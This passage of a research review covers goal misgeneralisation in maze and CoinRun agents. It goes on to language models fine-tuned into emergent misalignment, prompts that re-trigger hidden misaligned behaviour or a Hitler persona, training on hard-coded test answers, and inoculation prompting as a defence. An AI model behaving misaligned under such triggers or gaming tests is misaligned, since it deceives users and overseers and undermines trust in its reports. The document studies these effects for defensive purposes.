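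Mini and colleagues then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of these channels had high values at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze. This changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

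When the researchers set one of the 32,768 values, in a single channel, to 5.5, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was harder to steer to places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so the network probably tracks cheese in other ways too.

A broader edit used the difference between the network's activity with the cheese present and with it absent. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it seek the corner less.

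### Several goals or one learned poorly

Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on context, which would fit shard theory. Features of the maze partly predict which way the agent goes, and the researchers could weaken cheese-seeking and strengthen corner-seeking at the same time without the two edits interfering with each other.

One imperfectly learned goal could produce much the same behaviour. Suppose the network scores a location higher if it contains cheese or is closer to the top-right corner, and lower if it is farther from the agent. The agent would go to cheese that was nearby or near the corner, and otherwise to the corner. Its choices would depend on the same kinds of distance that Mini and colleagues identified, but its single goal would be to reach the place most like those where it was rewarded before.

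However, Mini and colleagues separated the two drives in only one direction, by reducing cheese-seeking while the agent still went to the corner. An agent that heads to the top right unless cheese diverts it would behave the same way. Further training might help distinguish the two accounts. If the drives are separate, penalising visits to an empty corner should have little effect on how the agent responds to cheese.

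### A changed goal or a changed perception

The maze edits show how hard it is to tell whether an agent is indifferent to a goal or fails to recognise it. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the screen. Mini and colleagues think the subtraction, which could be read as weakening a goal, probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at that location, although in a few mazes the two effects differed.

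There is more direct evidence that the agent fails to detect the coin in CoinRun. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. The expert was an agent trained with the coin in random places. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the first agent's action probabilities, that agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

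Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, on levels with the coin moved, to train two separate programs to decide when to call the expert. The first received the game screen, and called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and called for help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often were, rather than to coins. They suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, though an earlier layer of the network might still have detected it.

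The difference between the two networks makes sense given their training. The cheese's position varied among 25 squares, so locating it helped the maze agent earn reward. The CoinRun agent could earn every reward by reaching the end of the level, whether or not it detected the coin. Training in narrow contexts can therefore affect which objects an agent detects as well as which goals it pursues.

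CoinRun may fail Shah and colleagues' tuning test if the agent would first have to learn to see coins, in which case it wouldn't count as goal misgeneralisation by their definition. Langosco and colleagues' definition has no such requirement. Langosco and colleagues checked their test for goal-directed behaviour on scripted paths through a 20 by 20 grid. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But an agent that couldn't see the goal's new position might take the same path to the old one.

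Readable policies would make it easier to check whether an agent has learned the general goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree was good enough for that grid but had evidently not learned the general goal. A decision tree lists the observations behind each action, so a reader can see whether the goal's position is among them.

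### Remedies

Asking for help improved the CoinRun agent's results, but Trinh and colleagues found that asking at random times worked about as well as their best practical method. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their own algorithm to compare the training levels with 50 levels in which the coin had moved. Without using any rewards from the new levels, the algorithm produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. A person chose between them by looking at sample images. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary.

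*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) changed how training levels are selected. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. Suppose a policy that always goes to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 when it isn't. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, the policy's average return is 0.99, and training may still produce this policy. A second program that picks the levels with the highest regret would keep choosing that 1%, because the policy earns nothing there. Training aims to minimise regret on the worst levels such a program can find, hence the name minimax regret.

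Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its return on any mix of the available levels is within the same margin of the best achievable. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when the levels that distinguish the two goals are rare. The proof assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level and that the second program always finds the levels with the highest regret.

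They tested this on new versions of the maze and keys-and-chests tasks. Ordinary training on randomly chosen levels needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals when the alternative was a corner or a pile of keys, and about 1% when it was a dish that usually lay under the cheese. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced method, which edits high-regret levels to make similar ones and had access to the exact best return, worked well in all three tasks even when only 1 level in 100,000 did.

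In practice, the best possible return on a level is usually unknown. When the same method estimated it from the highest return seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was too low. Choosing the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret also failed, because typically about 80% of the levels chosen in the corner task were impossible to solve.

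Longer training could partly replace regret-based methods. In the dish task, ordinary training eventually succeeded when separating levels made up 0.1% of the training levels, but it needed more than 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The dish task also directly tests the effect of salience. In the main experiments, the agent's observations marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. With one marking for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when separating levels were very rare. Extra dish markings made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish, though the rewards had not changed. The linear coin agent similarly relied more on colour when colour was a stronger feature.

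Regret-based training still needs levels that separate the intended goal from the alternative. When the starting set had none, it worked only if the editing step could create them. It also needs correct rewards in those levels, and designers are often least sure what the reward should be in rare or unusual situations.

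## Experiments with agents trained on two goals in turn

Langosco and colleagues' agents each learned a single task, but developers often train a system in stages with different objectives. A goal from an early stage might persist through later stages, disappear, or change what the agent learns next. Brown and Young studied this by training some maze agents on one goal and others on two in turn.

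### The mazes and the agents

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the maze as an image and can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal, and the next one takes place in a new maze.

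Every object has a colour and a shape. The 12 possible training goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue second goals because they expected blue to behave like red. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on reward, bringing the total to 298.

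Each test maze contained two objects. The tests added the colour green and two more shapes, none of which had been part of any goal, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes per pair, for a total of about 8.2 million episodes across all agents. An agent trained without distractors had only seen one object at a time, so its training had never rewarded it for choosing between two.

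### What the agents went on to pursue

The object scores described earlier showed that the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Agents didn't pursue most of the objects they met, but those trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of them.

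To see which features mattered, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects with a given colour or shape. Shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the walls were also black. But the relative influence of shape and colour depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

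This seems to conflict with the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line, which usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of that task and traced much of the preference to how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, although they differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. An agent that chose the green line might appear to prefer shape when it was following the green channel.

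Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each used a single channel, which avoids this overlap. However, they trained each agent from only one seed. They argue that using many combinations of goals serves a similar purpose to using more seeds, which is reasonable for averages over many agents but less so for results from individual ones. Among 512 agents that differed only in their seed, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The preference for shape may also be specific to convolutional networks, which Brown and Young used, since earlier work found that these tend to classify images by shape.

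The two-stage agents kept much of what they had learned in the first stage. One that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, even though the second goal had neither feature. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on them. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that later training weakens but doesn't remove the effects of the text a language model first learns from.

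If the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about whatever was new in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its preference for red grew instead. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. It seems to happen here because an agent that already reaches the new goal has little left to learn from the second stage. In the training records, reward usually fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some runs where the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued, it didn't fall at all.

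Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less when they were trained on the cross second than when they were trained on it first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, called latent weights. It simulates how training would change these weights and uses the result to predict which objects the agent will choose.

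The first step is to give each object a value. A list φ has an entry for each of the four colours and six shapes, equal to 1 for the two features the object has and 0 for the rest. If w is the list of latent weights, the object's value is

V = φ·Sw

S is the salience matrix, a ten-by-ten table that converts the latent weights into a value for each feature. It allows some features to gain value faster than others, and training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.

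The second step is the preference function, which turns values into choices. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is

P(a) = e^(V_a) / (e^(V_a) + e^(V_b) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero. When the goal is the only object, the probability of reaching it is p = σ(V), where σ is the S-shaped function from the coin example.

The third step simulates training by changing the weights in the direction that most increases

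J = p + τ h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The function h is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. Including it keeps p below 1, which allows for agents that don't always reach their goal. A larger τ means a less effective agent. Each step then changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − τV) σ(V)(1 − σ(V)) Sᵀφ

where Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged. This resembles the update for the linear coin agent, but the factor (1 − τV) makes learning stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The method simulates 100 steps for each stage, and the second stage begins with the weights that the first one produced.

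The last step is to fit S, τ and the starting weight to the agents' observed choices. Together these comprise 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share. Once they are fitted, the method can predict, without training another agent, the preferences that a new sequence of goals would produce.

Training on a goal without distractors always moves the weights in the same direction, Sᵀφ, until the goal is worth 1/τ. All the weight settings that give the goal this value form a hyperplane, a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space of possible weights. The direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to that surface, so training takes the weights to its nearest point. In geometry this is called a projection, and its formula is

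w_new = w + [(1/τ − V) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

where V is the goal's value before the stage begins. Each stage therefore makes the smallest change to the weights that gives the new goal its full value. Values that have little to do with the new goal barely change, which explains why early preferences persist. If the goal already has some value, the weights start closer to the surface and move less, so the goal's new features gain less. This accounts for blocking. A distractor complicates the picture because the updates also lower the distractor's value, so the weights no longer move in a single direction.

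### A worked example

The projection formula also gives the change in value of any other object φ′:

change in V′ = (1/τ − V) × (φ′·SSᵀφ) / (φ·SSᵀφ)

The fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal. Brown and Young's fitted table for SSᵀ has an entry for each pair of features, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of the entries for their features.

Suppose all weights start at zero and the agent trains on a red cross until the cross's value stops changing. The red cross's similarity with itself is 12.570, the sum of the entries for red with itself (4.516), cross with itself (8.882), and red with cross (−0.414, counted twice). Its similarity is 8.653 with a black cross and 3.664 with a red plus. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the red cross ends with a value of 1/0.698, or 1.43. The black cross ends with a value of 0.99, which is 8.653/12.570 of the red cross's value, and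 the red plus ends with 0.42, which is 3.664/12.570 of it.

If the agent then meets a black cross and a red plus in the same maze, it reaches neither in about 19% of episodes. In the other episodes, it chooses the cross σ(0.99 − 0.42) ≈ 64% of the time.

Applying the formula twice gives predictions for two-stage training. The values in the table below are calculated from the fitted tables, not measured in real agents. The last column repeats the calculation using the fitted starting weight of −0.372 instead of zero.

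| Training goals, in order | Value of black cross | Value of red plus | Cross chosen, starting from zero | Cross chosen, starting from −0.372 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.99 | 0.42 | 64% | 85% |
| Red diamond | 0.02 | 1.04 | 26% | 16% |
| Blue diamond, red cross | 1.20 | 0.66 | 63% | 84% |
| Red diamond, red cross | 0.59 | 1.29 | 33% | 25% |
| Red cross, red diamond | 1.00 | 1.16 | 46% | 51% |

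Training first on a blue diamond barely changes the agent's choice between the black cross and the red plus. The blue diamond's value, which starts at zero, is still 1.30 after the second stage, whereas an agent trained only on the red cross would give it a value of −0.12.

Training on a red diamond before the red cross reverses the preference between the black cross and the red plus. The red cross already has a value of 0.60 by the end of the first stage, so the second stage has to add only 0.83. The black cross ends up with a value of 0.59 instead of 0.99, while the red plus gains value in both stages. If the red cross comes first, the black cross keeps its full value and the two objects have nearly equal values. Three of the agents in the table finish training on the same red cross, but one of them mostly prefers the red plus.

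### How much order matters

Brown and Young compared their method with several simpler or altered versions of it. They measured error as how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero meaning a perfect match. The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

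| Version | Error, all agents | Error, one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order-blind: ignores which goal came first | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds combinations of features, but no other effects between them | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Memoryless: uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

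The memoryless version picked the preferred object in 77.3% of pairs, compared with 87.7% for the full method, so the first stage clearly matters. The order-blind version did almost as well as the full method, at 87.1%. When Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time, the difference in error between the order-blind version and the full method was smaller than the standard error of either.

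One reason may be that the order of the goals makes little difference for most of the agents. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 had goals with no feature in common and eight trained on the same goal twice. Only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature, the case in which Brown and Young found strong effects of order.

The harder test gives better evidence that the projections capture something real. The full and order-blind versions make the same predictions for one-stage agents, so fitting them to such agents should give similar numbers. The full method's advantage on two-stage agents must then come mostly from simulating the stages in order. Brown and Young still think the method may not fully capture how order works.

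*What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) describes work relating the errors of a network trained on a sequence of tasks to the total distance between consecutive tasks. In latent policy gradients, the distance that matters is instead between the current weights and the surface for the next goal, so it depends on everything the agent has already learned.

It is less certain that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Brown and Young fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices and found that the lowest error possible under this assumption was 0.125. Fitting a separate value for every object for each agent reduced the error to 0.092, but required more than twice as many fitted numbers. Including combinations of features also improved the predictions when the method had no other way to represent interactions between features. Some agents may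 therefore have learned to value a particular combination, such as a red cross, more than the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

### Changing the surroundings instead of the objects

These experiments show that an agent's whole training history can affect what it pursues in a new situation, so its latest goal alone is not enough to predict this. But the new situations differed from training only in their objects. Brown and Young always used the same kind of maze, so they didn't test whether an agent would pursue a red cross less in a maze that looked different.

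An agent's surroundings could affect which goal it pursues even when the objects stay the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. The researchers suggested that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued, although they often couldn't explain its choice.

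To predict such a change, latent policy gradients, like the linear coin agent, would need features for combinations, such as "cross on a green floor". Adding the surroundings as a separate feature would not be enough, because a green floor would add the same value to both objects and so would not affect the agent's choice between them.

Researchers who model animal learning have changed the surroundings between stages of training. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) trained Q-learning agents in a T-shaped maze under red light. Both arms gave a reward of 1, and the left arm gave an extra 10. The researchers then switched to white light and removed the extra reward. The agents kept going left for about 50 trials before their preference began to fade. The preference returned when the researchers restored the red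 light without the extra reward.

The agents therefore applied what they had learned under red light to white light at first, and tied it to red light only after the two settings had given different rewards. After the first stage, the network's later layers hardly distinguished the two lights, but by the end of the second stage they represented them very differently. When Walther and colleagues instead tested agents under a third light after the white one, the old preference returned more strongly the more the new light resembled the original red.

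This result depended on experience replay, in which an agent stores past experiences and keeps training on them. Agents that could store only 150 experiences instead of 5,000 lost their preference sooner and didn't regain it under red light. Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, found similar results with white and blue light. Agents with replay returned to their old behaviour even when the two lights differed only slightly, but agents that could train only on their last five trials did not. In another version, the reward moved to the right arm under blue light. When the white light came back, agents with replay immediately went left again.

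Brown and Young's agents had no such store. PPO collected 256 steps of experience at a time, trained on them and then discarded them. The agents' early preferences may have survived because the second stage gave no evidence against them. When the second stage had no distractors, the first goal was absent from the maze, so the agents never learned that reaching it no longer earned a reward. In the T-shaped maze, by contrast, the left arm remained, and the agents repeatedly found that it no longer gave the extra reward.

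An experiment could combine the two approaches by keeping Brown and Young's objects and giving the maze floor a pattern. Patterns would be safer than colours, since a coloured floor could make some objects harder to see. One group of agents would train on a red cross on a striped floor and then on a blue diamond on a dotted floor. A comparison group would train on the same goals in the same order, but with both patterns in both stages. All agents would then choose between the two objects on striped, dotted and unfamiliar floors. If the first group had tied its goals to their surroundings, it should choose the red cross more often on stripes than on dots, and this difference should be smaller in the comparison group.

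Half the agents in the first group could also meet the red cross as a distractor on the dotted floor, where going to it would waste steps. This would give them an incentive to use the floor pattern, much as the change in reward did for the agents under coloured lights. The researchers could test the effect of salience by varying how different the patterns look. They could also compare PPO with Q-learning with and without replay. Each condition would need many random seeds because agents can differ a lot through chance alone.

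A further experiment could test whether agents discount a reward because its setting is unfamiliar. The researchers would give half of the maze a striped floor and the other half a pattern the agent had never seen, then place identical red crosses in both halves, equally far from the agent. With the crosses on different floors, the effect of the floor would no longer cancel out, and an agent that discounted the unfamiliar setting would go to the cross on the stripes more than half the time. Separate trials with a single cross on the new floor would test whether the agent could still recognise and reach it, and trials with no objects would test whether it preferred to stay on stripes.

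## Language models fine-tuned to behave differently by context

Brown and Young changed the objects in their mazes but not the surroundings. Experiments with language models often vary the context instead, since a few words in a prompt can change it. Most of these studies use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers, without a reward signal. They show how gradient training ties behaviour to context, but they don't directly test what a model learns from reward.

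If every training example shows the linear coin agent approaching the coin, supervised training changes its weights at each step by α(1 − σ(z))x, whereas reinforcement learning with a reward r changed them by α r σ(z)(1 − σ(z))x. Both steps point in the direction x, so the effect on another situation x′ depends on the overlap x·x′ either way. The reinforcement learning step is also multiplied by σ(z), the probability that the agent approaches, so when z is −4 and the reward is 1, the supervised step is about 56 times as large. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore quickly teach a behaviour that a model almost never shows and that would rarely be rewarded in reinforcement learning.

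### Misalignment that needs a cue

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on many unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on programming answers that contained security flaws. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things other than code. In studies of emergent misalignment, another language model usually judges the answers, and coherent answers that score very low for alignment count as misaligned.

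Several remedies seem to prevent this, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of open-ended questions. But when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about historical guests at a seafood dinner. The researchers chose these three questions from eight, so the rates don't show the average size of the effect.

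The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard prompts, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. They then added an instruction to write each answer inside a Python template, as in the training data. The rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% for one trained on 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 31.2% and 43.3%.

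In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) attribute this pattern to a spurious correlation. In the mixed data, the context of the bad answers never appears with a good answer, so a model can learn to behave badly whenever it detects that context. The linear coin agent similarly learned to rely only on colour when it earned rewards in green rooms and punishments in red ones.

Benign training worked better when it came after the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. With the Python template, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, although this was still about ten times the rate without the template. The linear agent behaves similarly, because later training in red rooms also lowers the coin's weight, which the agent uses in green rooms too. The two GPT-4o experiments used different amounts of data, so the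 order may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Training data can teach a useful skill and an unwanted trait at the same time. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing the instruction when people use the model. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

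Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

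Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2, on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. The model later wrote correct programs more often if the training prompts had asked for this hard-coding than if they had not. In four of the five cases they examined, instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method was sensitive to wording. In a task where users proposed solutions, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

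Suppressing a trait doesn't ensure that the model learns the right alternative. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation prompting on models that agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems. It reports that agreement fell by 20.9 percentage points on average when the instruction came after the user's message, but the models corrected the user's mistake in less than 0.6% of responses. They mostly refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the mistake.

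### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model can still show the trait, and the prompts that bring it back are hard to guess. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" produced misaligned answers from a model they had inoculated while training it on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

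Researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a technique called inoculation. Seven of the ten new models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when tested without the instruction. When the instruction was present, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than without inoculation. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back. Results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it triggered the persona.

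*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a related failure in models trained to associate bad behaviour with an invented word. The models often still behaved badly when the training instruction was negated, so the word itself seemed to matter more than the sentence's meaning.

Some of these triggers may work because they produce internal activity similar to that seen in training. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of inoculated Qwen 2.5 models just before they answered. They then tested how well its similarity to the average activity over the training examples predicted which prompts would bring a trait back. For misaligned answers, the rank correlations were 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. When a separate text model was used to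 measure the similarity of the prompts' wording and meaning, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. For a habit of writing in capitals, the internal measure gave about 0.9 in both models, while the text measure gave slightly negative correlations. These results fit the role of the overlap x·x′ in the linear agent. But the researchers didn't alter the internal activity, so they can't show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

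### Training on a model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns from its own answers, which is called on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this without rewards. They had GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation instruction, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction. When they later asked it unrelated questions with the instruction still present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the wrong trivia answers came from another model. On-policy training also stopped two other prompts from acting as triggers, one that resembled the instruction and one that contradicted it. In a similar experiment, on-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

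Adding written reasoning to the training examples also reduced the effect. With the inoculation instruction present, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of this fall can't have come from the reasoning's content, because the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with empty markers.

### How much of inoculation is conditionalisation

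Inoculation uses an instruction that describes the unwanted trait during training and then removes it, so later prompts differ from those in training. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this difference accounts for part of inoculation's effect. If every training example contains the same sentence, a model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence is about.

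They tested this by training models with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the planet Venus, in place of the inoculation instruction. They also replaced the instruction with many rephrasings, often thousands, so that the training data did not repeat one fixed wording. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence from seven setups, most of which came from the two earlier papers on inoculation.

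| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Inoculation reduced both wanted and unwanted traits | Rephrasing restored some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing styles or languages | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Exploiting flawed scoring rules | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
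| Hard-coded programs | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Rephrasing usually brought back much of the unwanted trait along with the wanted one. In the setup with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise better, the opposite of the expected effect. Each point in the results came from a single training run, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

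The linear agent can separate the two effects. Let z be the score for showing a trait, and suppose it depends on two equally strong features, one always present and one present only with the training prompt. Without a prompt, z starts at −4, so the model shows the trait 2% of the time. Training stops when z reaches 4 with the prompt present.

An irrelevant prompt adds nothing to z at first, so training has to raise z by 8. Half of that rise goes to the feature that is always present, so z is 0 when the prompt is removed. If an inoculation prompt adds 6 from the start, training has to raise z by only 2, and z is −3 without the prompt. For a wanted trait that it doesn't mention, the inoculation prompt has the same effect as an irrelevant one. The table gives the probability of each trait after training, with no prompt.

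| Prompt during training | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One irrelevant prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One inoculation prompt | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ten inoculation prompts in turn | 0.10 | 0.96 |

In this example, a fixed inoculation prompt suppresses both traits, but the unwanted one much more. Varying the prompt restores the wanted trait and brings back little of the unwanted one. In most of the real setups, more of the unwanted trait came back, perhaps because some rephrasings drew it out only weakly during training. Real rephrasings also share a meaning, which a model can tie its behaviour to even when the wording varies.

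Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as its inventors describe rather than through conditionalisation. Other results support this. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled one of their working instructions but didn't mention the flaws in the code, and it failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and inoculation prompts outperformed placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, whereas conditionalisation alone would leave none.

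The size of the effect may also depend on which trait researchers measure. In some of Riché and Warncke's setups, irrelevant prompts suppressed emergent misalignment more than the narrow behaviour the training examples taught directly. In a reply to a reader, one of them suggested that conditionalisation may first weaken traits that are only side effects of training. If so, an irrelevant prompt could look selective simply because the unwanted trait is further from the training examples than the wanted one.

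### Examples that separate behaviour from context

If a correlation in the data causes the problem, adding examples that break it should help. Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice, mixed with ordinary good answers. They then asked the models unrelated questions, preceded by a sentence that described the user's situation but contained no request. When that sentence came from the same field as the bad advice, the models gave misaligned answers 18.9% of the time for security, 41.9% for legal and 58.2% for medical.

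The ContextLift method copies opening sentences from the fine-tuning data and adds them to some of the ordinary questions, leaving the good answers unchanged. This reduced the three rates to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8% without increasing the amount of data. Repeating the ordinary questions without the added sentences didn't help. Using sentences from everyday conversations instead gave about three-quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from showing the model good answers after any description of a situation. The method narrowed where the behaviour appeared but didn't remove it, as the models still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users asked for advice in the original field.

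A similar change improves inoculation. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, assumed that a developer can identify a few examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They paired these clean examples with various other prompts, kept the inoculation prompt on the rest, and repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of training. Across six setups with three training runs each, this preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation and produced less of the unwanted one. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the variety of contexts also mattered. Mistakenly including examples with the unwanted trait among the clean ones made that trait appear more, while leaving clean examples in the inoculated group did little harm.

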